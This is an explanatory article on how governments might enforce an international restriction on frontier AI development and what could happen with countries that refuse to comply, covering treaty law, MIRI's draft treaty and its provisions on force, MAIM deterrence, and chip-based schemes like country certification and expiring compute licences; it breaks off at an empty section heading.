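# Countries that would not comply with an international restriction on AI development

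## What an AI restriction would require of governments, and how enforcement can fail

An international restriction on AI development would be an agreement among governments, so far hypothetical, to limit the building of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI. Its proponents are mostly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, which its makers might be unable to control. The restriction would take effect only where governments accepted and enforced it, and some would probably do neither.

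Suppose that most governments agree to ban training AI systems above a certain size, but one government declines. Its country has several large data centres full of the specialised chips that AI training needs. A company there, either local or relocated from abroad to escape the rules at home, starts a training run that would be a crime almost anywhere else. The agreement's inspectors have no right to enter the data centre, and the government has not broken the agreement because it never joined. If the resulting system is dangerous, it could also harm people in other countries.

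### What a restriction could cover

The simplest restriction is a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A training threshold is the amount of FLOP above which an agreement monitors or prohibits a training run. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can in theory perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second but in practice achieves perhaps 40% of that, so 3,000 of them would need a little over three months to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, beginning with GPT-4, according to an estimate in the *Summary* of a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

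A run of that size needs a building, a power supply and a great many chips, so proposals also cover the hardware. Chips are easier to track than software, which is easy to copy and hide. They are physical and expensive, and they come from very few firms. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. An agreement could require governments to register large clusters of chips, inspect them, and track each sale.

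A cap on compute becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If better methods halved the requirement every year (the real rate is uncertain), a system that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP today would take $10^{24}$ in a little over three years, and a fixed threshold might no longer cover it. Some proposals would therefore also restrict research on training methods and more efficient chips. Such research is much harder to police than a warehouse of hardware, since a researcher can do much of the work on a laptop.

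An agreement could also restrict the release of models, by requiring tests before a model goes on the market or by forbidding companies to publish the trained parameters of the strongest models. No government can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, once copies exist. A rule on publication therefore depends more on every country joining than a rule on chips does, because one country that lets a company publish a model undoes the rule for all the others, while a country with few chips can't train much.

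OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in late November 2026, suggests limiting AI by capability, with progress past each threshold conditional on adequate safeguards. Capability would be measured using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. This is closer to what people worry about than a count of operations, but it requires someone to test the model, and a government outside the agreement would not be obliged to allow that.

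National governments would have to enforce any restriction, because no international police force can search a data centre, seize chips or prosecute a chief executive. Those powers belong to the state where the data centre is located. A treaty would place duties on states, which would then have to pass them on to companies. Each member would have to pass a law, assign an agency to enforce it, hire inspectors who understand the subject, and punish firms that break the rules, possibly including firms it regards as national champions. A state can also forbid its own companies to do abroad what it bans at home, which would help with firms that move to another country but not with that country's own firms. The Carnegie Endowment paper *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise predicts that much AI regulation will happen at the domestic level, and it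 calls for international backstops in case governments prove "unable or unwilling" to do their part.

### How a treaty binds a state

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to it. The main way to bind a state without its agreement is through the UN Security Council, which can impose binding measures on all UN members when it finds a threat to peace. But each of the Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a measure, so the Council could not force an AI restriction on either of them, or on a country that either one protects.

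A state usually joins a treaty in stages. After negotiators adopt a text, the government signs it. Signing normally signals an intention to join and obliges the government only not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state then formally agrees to be bound by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament. Once enough states have ratified, the treaty enters into force and those states become its parties.

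These stages can take years. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024 after two years of work. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* called it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The European Union, the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada signed it, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. The European Parliament later approved EU membership by 455 votes to 101. The EU's member governments still had to give final approval in the Council of the EU, according to SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. This was a comparatively easy treaty, since it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap training runs. The Carnegie paper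 argued in 2024 that formal conventions would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term.

A country can also usually leave an arms control treaty legally by giving notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and MIRI's draft AI treaty would require twelve. The country must meet its obligations until the notice period ends, after which the treaty no longer binds it.

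### Four enforcement gaps

An enforcement gap is the difference between what a restriction requires and what governments enforce, whether or not they have joined it. It can arise in four ways.

*A state never joins.* India has never signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), so it did not violate the treaty by building a nuclear arsenal. Other governments could object and impose sanctions, but the treaty gave nobody a right to inspect India's weapons plants.

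*A party lacks the capacity to enforce.* A poor country might ratify in good faith and then host a large data centre for foreign customers, but employ nobody who can tell a forbidden training run from ordinary cloud computing. Related kinds of work already have this shortage. High-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to incidents and low-income countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

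*A party cheats.* The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons, then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme for years. A milder form of cheating is to enforce the rules loosely at home. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2024 that China had relaxed some of its domestic AI rules, and their enforcement, to avoid holding back its industry. China was not breaking a treaty, but the same motive would exist under one. People disagree about how easily other countries would notice cheating. The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification and independent audit.

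Enforcement can fail when a party leaves the agreement. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. A state that left an AI agreement might keep the chips it had bought and the research it had seen while it was a member.

These failures need different remedies. Money and training would help the poor country with the data centre, but they wouldn't stop a country from cheating. Inspections might catch the cheating, but inspectors can't work in a country that never let them in.

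### Five means of influence

Other governments can try to close a gap by warning a government about the danger, rewarding it for restraint, punishing it for refusing, withholding what it needs, or attacking its facilities.

Most of these already have some counterpart in AI diplomacy. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, offered advice at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, when he urged states to begin talks on a common framework for AI risk, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He also wants a fund to help countries build up their AI capacity, with initial pledges of about three billion dollars, though Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no donors named. The fund would be an inducement if its money were conditional on restraint. Countries far from the frontier may insist on something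 like it, since Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* expects many of them to make their participation depend on a share of the benefits. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed a form of pressure in a message to the same summit, arguing that access to markets should depend on accepting a set of safety principles. The United States practises denial by restricting China's access to advanced chips, with some sales under licence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes. The policy is meant to keep an American lead and does not require restraint from China in return. Force has not yet been used over AI, and the usual precedent is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

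A crude piece of accounting brings out the difference between them. Let $G$ be what a government expects to gain from unrestricted development, including not falling behind a rival. Let $H$ be the harm that it believes its own restraint would spare it, $R$ any reward for restraint, and $P$ any penalty for refusing. The government restrains itself when

$$H + R + P > G.$$

Inducement raises $R$ and pressure raises $P$. Denial lowers $G$, since an AI project without chips yields little. Force can destroy the project, and the threat of force also raises $P$. Advice alone is the weakest of the five, because it changes neither a government's desire for growth nor its fear of a neighbour taking the lead.

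Advice can work if it convinces a government that $H$ is larger than it had thought, which might happen if the evidence is new and comes from someone the government trusts. But $H$ counts only the harm that the country's own restraint would prevent, so a government can believe the whole warning and still refuse to stop. If everyone else has already stopped, it may think it is fairly safe whatever it does, and carry on (this is free riding). If its rivals have not stopped, it may think that stopping alone would prevent very little.

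### The nuclear precedent

Comparisons with nuclear weapons are common throughout the debate. In 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, for superintelligence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea.

Under the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, most parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other parties must accept safeguards, under which IAEA inspectors count nuclear material, check it against what the state has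 declared, and use seals and cameras to detect whether any goes missing. The inspectors can report a diversion but have no power to stop one. Almost every country belongs to the treaty, but four nuclear-armed states are now outside it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined (Israel has never confirmed that it has the weapons), and North Korea announced its withdrawal, though some parties dispute whether it left lawfully.

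### No binding limit on frontier AI exists

As of early December 2026, no binding international limit on frontier AI exists, and governments have not announced negotiations on the text of one, though they have issued several appeals. In September, 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* explained that the call sets no thresholds and is not binding. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories.

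Company heads as well as governments joined Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the 9 November declaration whose principles Macron wanted to tie to market access. It commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported further commitments, including warning one another of serious incidents and, for developers, having a way to shut their systems down. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) classifies the text as a diplomatic statement, which is a fair label. The Barbados summit later that month ended in a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung found no sign that Washington or Beijing had committed to it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026)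 reported that the two countries have agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (American officials now use "super intelligence" for AI in general), but this commits them only to talk.

No country has yet refused to join a binding limit on frontier AI, or cheated on one. Any claim about what holdouts would do has to be based on proposals, models, how governments treat AI now, and older treaties.

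### Where the views divide

MIRI and others who want a worldwide ban hold that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone, so they think a ban must be enforced even on countries that reject it, by force if everything else fails. Others would accept an agreement among fewer countries. The states whose firms make chips and chipmaking equipment could join with the largest markets to keep outsiders from building anything very dangerous and to make membership worthwhile. A third group expects governments to hold back out of self-interest once they understand the risk, though critics think self-interest will lead them to race.

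Much of this depends on facts about how much one non-participating country could build with the chips it has or could get, and how soon anyone would find out. It also depends on whether governments refuse because they doubt the danger, fear a rival, or want the money, since their reasons affect which of the five means has any chance of working. The nuclear record should show what pressure and force have achieved against determined states. Environmental and weapons treaties should show whether an agreement without important members still makes the world safer or mostly constrains the countries that comply.

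## The case for a worldwide ban backed by force

A ban that left out one capable country would delay superintelligence without preventing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, it estimates that another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

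These rough figures from late 2025 count only the time a follower needs to reach the point where the leaders stopped. Nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is, and a follower might slow down once it had no newer American or Chinese models to learn from. But the MIRI staff who wrote the draft think that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue the goals its makers intend, that five more years of research might not be enough, and that the halt may have to last for decades. On that view, a delay of a couple of years would not help much, so the ban has to apply to everyone.

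The argument doesn't require disaster to be certain. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of human extinction reason enough, and they point out that governments strictly regulate nuclear power to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million will find it absurd to bomb a data centre, and much of the disagreement about force is about how likely extinction is.

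### How the draft treaty would work

The United States and China would lead a coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would run the inspections. The treaty would prohibit any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Companies could keep using their existing models but could not train them further with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP.

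The treaty's upper limit is low enough to forbid anyone from repeating training runs that companies had completed by 2025. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about $5 \times 10^{24}$, both over the limit. They chose a cautious limit because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

The draft would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about \$500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the threshold for monitoring and about five years to reach the threshold for prohibition. Someone might try to evade these limits by spreading a large training run over many small clusters, so the draft counts chips as one cluster if a fast enough connection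 joins them. It also restricts research on training across scattered machines.

The treaty also restricts research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, faster than the halving assumed earlier. After three years at that rate, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP could achieve what takes $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP today. A country outside the treaty could continue this research, and its results might spread.

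Inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site in a member country within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Council approves these inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for this. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a very similar text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets a majority of a 15-member council order an inspection. That council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Majority voting would make it harder for one power to obstruct an inspection, though the United States and China might like it less.

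### What members would owe each other over outsiders

Under Article I, each party must prevent the development of superintelligence in its territory. It must also assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent it in non-participating states. Parties therefore have no duty to enforce the ban on outsiders, as MIRI explains in a summary of the draft. A small member could meet its obligation by not interfering. Secretly supplying chips to a non-participating state would presumably break it. The draft also encourages members to spy on outside projects but does not require it.

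Article I also denies countries that don't join any AI chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. This goes well beyond the NPT, which has no general rule against selling civilian reactors to non-members. A state that refused to join would lose access to much of the AI economy before other countries considered attacking it.

Article XII allows attacks when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. Except in an emergency, members must first try other measures, such as trade and asset restrictions, economic sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, a member may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware by military action. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must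 limit harm to civilians where practical. The attacker must publish its reasons, name its targets, and stop once the danger has passed. It may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government.

The other members promise not to retaliate against such an attack or treat it as aggression, which is probably their most important obligation to one another. If the United States destroyed a data centre in a country friendly to China, Beijing would already have agreed not to respond.

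Several details make Article XII broader than it looks. A single member can attack without the Council's prior approval. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, a Council member could apparently block a finding against itself. Under the treaty's definitions, any unauthorised AI development beyond its training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. A country outside the treaty with 1,000 H100s, which would cost about \$31 million at 2025 prices, could exceed $10^{24}$ FLOP in about a month. It could then become a military target even if it only wanted to build a better chatbot in its own language. The proportionality requirement might protect it, but the treaty's members would decide what counts as proportionate.

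A state that left the treaty would still face the threat of force under Article XII. During its twelve months' notice, it would also have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues concede that effective barriers to withdrawal are hard to design, and suggest additions such as kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

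### Deterrence without a treaty

States might restrain one another without signing an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. States that expect this have little reason to try. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens sabotage before the rival has finished.

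*Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI's critique of the idea, describes how the sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger is what Hendrycks calls an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems do AI research without human involvement and so build their own successors.

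The two schemes differ in whose consent they need. The MIRI draft needs the United States and China to agree first, and then other states to join, admit inspectors, move their chips, and tolerate attacks by fellow members. According to the draft, most governments would probably join willingly once they understood the danger. Members could threaten a non-participating state without its consent. The simplest form of MAIM needs nobody's consent, although the rival must believe the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that more stable forms would include verification, which governments would have to agree to. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to do so, and doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations.

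MAIM also aims for less than a ban. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but expects it to slow AI progress, not halt it permanently. Two rivals who advanced at about the same pace might never provoke each other to serious sabotage. Their continued progress could be tolerable to someone who mainly fears that one country will dominate the rest, but not to someone who thinks any superintelligence would kill everyone.

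### Nuclear retaliation

An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war, so no coalition could safely impose the ban by force on the United States or China, and the MIRI draft depends on both countries wanting it. If either withdrew later, Article XII would still formally apply, but to enforce it, another state would have to be willing to attack a nuclear superpower.

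Some proponents accept this risk. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on the book's website, says that preventing human extinction would justify limited military action, or even war if the other side escalated. It also argues that the threat should be so clear that nobody has to carry it out. A leader who faced an alliance of major powers convinced that their survival was at stake would probably back down, even if he thought they were wrong. It adds that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons because its leaders don't want to die. By the same reasoning, a government would probably not respond to the loss of a data centre with a suicidal nuclear strike. The first steps on the escalation ladder are also less provocative than a missile strike, since a government that cannot tell who corrupted its training run may not know whom to retaliate against.

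This reply weakens as projects become harder to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if developers learned to protect themselves well against cyberattacks and other interference, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

There is also some doubt about whether a rival's superintelligence would threaten a nuclear power's survival as much as MAIM assumes. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that even an attempt to disable an enemy's whole arsenal with advanced AI would probably miss dozens of warheads. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports a related view from the researcher Edward Geist, who thinks that AI may help states to hide their weapons. Both arguments are about a disarming first strike, so they don't show how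 a state would respond to sabotage. But a government that trusted its warheads to survive would have less reason to sabotage a rival in the first place. (It would have as much reason as before to fear a superintelligence that nobody controlled.)

Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a single superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. If the two disasters are about equally bad, a strike makes sense only when it lowers the probability of superintelligence by more than it raises the probability of nuclear war. A strike on a small country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally could plausibly meet that condition, but a strike on Russia is much less likely to, especially if it would set the project back by only a year.

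### Whether anyone would believe the threat

*Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions for deterrence. There must be a red line that the target has to cross before it can commit the forbidden act, and others must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The threatened harm must outweigh what the target would gain from the act, and the target must respond to incentives.

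It is doubtful that sabotage could stop a rival's AI development. Developers watch training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if someone corrupts one. *Refining MAIM* reports that the Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and that AI hardware may be more varied and spread over more sites. In the war games it describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued at a slower pace. These few exercises show what players found plausible, which may differ from what governments would do.

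Partial success is a serious problem when the prize is large. In the inequality given earlier, sabotage that succeeds with probability $q$ reduces the expected gain from $G$ to $(1-q)G$. Take a leader who does not believe in the danger and has no offer of a reward, so that $H$ and $R$ are both zero. The threat then deters him only if

$$P > (1-q)G, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 1 - \frac{P}{G}.$$

If a leader thinks winning is worth a hundred times the penalty, sabotage must have at least a 99% chance of success to deter him. A larger penalty would lower that requirement, but imposing one means attacking things other than the AI project, which raises the risk of war. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, make a related objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged,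 so it may as well keep going.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. A government that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It might also avoid the riskiest methods if those were the most likely to provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja also think sabotage would work better than critics suppose, at least for now. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. Security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

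MIRI recommends intervening earlier, with red lines at advanced chip manufacturing and at the concentration of chips in data centres, where an attacker would have more time and a clearer target. The draft treaty only partly follows this recommendation, because it leaves existing chips in place under supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could therefore break out of the treaty quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more if the world had dismantled the chips and the factories.

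States' willingness to attack is harder to assess than their capability. Scher and colleagues wrote out Article XII in full, though similar treaties leave such provisions unstated, partly so that potential violators would know what to expect. They cite attacks on Iranian nuclear sites and a 1998 bombing campaign meant to reduce Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction as evidence that states do sometimes act. But their draft gives members a right to attack without obliging them to use it, so each member could leave the job to another. The threat would be credible if it came from governments that sincerely expected superintelligence to kill their own citizens, but much less so if they had signed mainly to please Washington and Beijing.

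### Acting on wrong information

A state that plans to intervene at the right moment has to know when that is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* calls this dependence on timing a critical vulnerability of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, lists the difficulty of observing a rival's progress as one of the main limits of the nuclear comparison.

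An intelligence recursion is especially hard to detect. Researchers hand over their work to AI gradually, so there may be no clear point at which a foreign government can say that one has begun. A model that is good at ordinary programming may also be good at AI research, and even its developers can't reliably predict its abilities. Experts also disagree about how much time governments would have to respond. David Abecassis, one of MIRI's drafters, thinks a recursion could take days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years.

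They reply to the general worry by arguing that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that regular talks and inspections would improve that information. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody seems eager to test the limit. That is a fair point about vague threats, but it does not supply the missing information. *Refining MAIM* finds the plan for inspections circular, since states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry it out.

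The MIRI draft makes the intelligence problem easier because countries outside the agreement are not supposed to have large clusters. Satellites can spot a large data centre, and its existence alone would be suspicious. Inspectors would still have no right to enter it, though, and it may be difficult to tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. The draft does not define "credible evidence".

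A government that took the danger seriously might attack on quite weak evidence. Suppose it believes that a superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, and that a certain site has a 1% chance of producing one. The expected death toll from leaving the site alone is then eight million, which would seem to justify a great deal of violence on a 1% suspicion. The belief that makes the government's threat of force credible also makes a mistaken attack more likely. Article XII's public statement and later review might discourage carelessness, but they would not protect the people at a harmless site that was attacked anyway.

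### Whether force would be legal

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack, when there is no time for anything else, but few accept a right to destroy something because it might become dangerous later. Israel claimed self-defence for its 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

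Article XII invokes Article 51 on the grounds that superintelligence would be so large and fast a threat that self-defence may require acting first. This argument has some merit, since waiting for an attack would be pointless if nobody survived it. But the draft applies the word "imminently" to the start of dangerous AI development, not to an attack. A company might begin a forbidden training run years before it could produce a superintelligence, with no intention of harming anyone. It would be very hard to call that an armed attack under current law. The book's website describes the people behind its version of the treaty as "not well-versed in international law" and includes a request for experts to review the text.

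Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments come to understand the stakes. That may happen, but it would not make an attack lawful today. Threatening an attack raises the same problem, because the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat of force is unlawful if the force itself would be. Milder steps are easier to defend. Sanctions are not force under the UN Charter, and a cyberattack that corrupts a model without physical damage may not be either, although it could still violate the other state's sovereignty.

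The treaty could not override the UN Charter's limits on the use of force, because Article 103 of the Charter puts Charter obligations above those in other treaties. Members could consent to certain operations on their own territory, so the legal case would be stronger against a member that cheated than against a state that never joined. The safest legal course against an outsider would be a Security Council resolution. A coalition led by the United States and China would have two of the five vetoes, and would need to persuade Russia, Britain and France not to use theirs. The draft treaty tells members to appeal to the Council before they attack, but lets them skip that step in an emergency.

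## The case for a smaller group that controls chips and markets

A government can stop selling a product without anyone else's permission. If the few states that control the supply of AI chips refused to sell them to a country, that country would struggle to build frontier AI, even without military strikes and whether or not it had joined a treaty. People who favour this approach think a restriction can begin with the main suppliers and the largest markets, which would give other countries a practical reason to join.

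A handful of governments have jurisdiction over the chip supply. The United States has jurisdiction over the designer Nvidia, Taiwan over the manufacturer TSMC, and the Netherlands over ASML, whose lithography machines print the circuits. Japanese and South Korean firms supply other parts and tools that are hard to replace. American export rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The nuclear trade is much less concentrated. The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use items that nuclear suppliers control, whereas many steps in making an AI chip involve only one to three companies.

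Suppliers also keep their leverage after a sale, because chips go out of date so quickly that a country with a large stockpile would fall behind within a few years. The restriction could be narrow. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so phones, cars and ordinary computers would be unaffected.

### Certifying whole countries

The idea of certifying countries goes back to Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and check whether each country's laws meet them and whether the country enforces those laws. It would certify the country as a whole and leave individual companies to the national regulator. In the version they sketch, a certified country would license any model that takes more than about $10^{24}$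 FLOP to train, any company that trains on a large scale, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips. (MIRI's draft treaty uses the same $10^{24}$ FLOP as an absolute ceiling.)

Countries without a certificate would lose export markets. Certified countries would ban imports of goods if any part of the supply chain used AI from an uncertified country, so a carmaker that designed its brakes with an uncertified model might be unable to sell its cars abroad. Certified countries could also refuse to export AI chips, models and other inputs. The Organization would decide which countries get a certificate, but governments would impose the bans under their own laws. To keep powerful countries involved, the Organization's board could reserve seats for those with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology.

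An excluded country would get back in by passing the missing laws and showing that it enforces them. If it lacked inspectors, the Organization could monitor its companies for it and leave any punishment to the government. Aviation regulators already give this kind of help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there, and the country resolved a serious safety problem.

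Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification. Under most treaties, including MIRI's draft, each member can leave it to the others to punish violators. Under this scheme, every member's law would already require the punishment, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. But if a very large market left, the remaining members might drop their bans one after another. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could still set up the club, and that the threat of losing trade would draw in others.

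Finance provides some evidence that this approach can work. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The share of countries that comply with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how this has affected money laundering. Following financial rules is also a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a technology that might decide a war.

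World trade law probably allows such bans, because it lets governments restrict trade to protect life or their essential security. A safety measure must not, however, be arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. The scheme covers only civilian AI, which is a more serious limitation. Its designers expect military and intelligence systems to need separate agreements, so a government could keep its certificate while its army trained a model that no company could get a licence for.

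### Chips in exchange for safeguards

Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that follow safety rules, called safeguards as in the nuclear case. An International AI Agency would write these rules and check whether countries follow them. Other countries could still buy ordinary chips. Belfield modeled the agreement on Article III of the NPT, which lets parties supply nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards.

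The Agency would help establish the facts, but the participating states would control the sales. They could reassess an excluded country if it began to comply. Belfield particularly wants to discourage "compute havens", countries that would attract AI companies with lax rules as tax havens attract money. Countries that supply chips would have an obvious motive to refuse them to a country that was undercutting their companies and endangering their citizens.

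The agreement would develop in four stages. Suppliers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record who owns it. This system could start with reports from only six companies. Random audits would follow. Manufacturers would then build controls into the chips, for example a test that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a signal. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the Agency only in the last stage. Belfield thinks building these institutions may take years or decades, which would be too late if superintelligence arrives sooner.

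Belfield's proposal starts from the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022, mainly to keep advanced chips from China. He thinks the Agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. He argues that his agreement would be less hostile than the controls as they stood in 2024, because a country that accepted verification could regain access.

### Licences that run out

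Refusing new sales does little about the chips a country already owns. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would also restrict those chips. Each chip would stop or slow down after a fixed number of operations unless its owner obtained a new licence from a national regulator or a treaty body. The authority could refuse if someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country or the owner had links to a banned organisation. Owners could install the licence from a physical device, so the requirement would also apply to chips with no internet connection.

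If each H100 had a licence for $10^{21}$ FLOP, it could run for about 29 days at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. A training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP on 3,000 chips would need three renewals, and the authority could stop the run at each renewal. The same run on 10,000 chips would finish on the first licence, so chips in large clusters would need smaller allowances. Someone could also split a run among several clusters, a risk that Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge for any limit on individual chips.

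This plan could exclude a single company or data centre as well as a whole country, and those excluded would regain access by meeting the authority's conditions for a new licence. Chip-producing countries would also agree to cap the number of advanced chips their factories make. An international council would classify buyers, and national agencies would grant or deny each export.

Much of the technology is unfinished. Developers could probably add licensing to existing chips within a year through a firmware update, but a well-funded state might tamper with it. Tamper-resistant hardware would need several more years of research.

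### Making access to markets conditional

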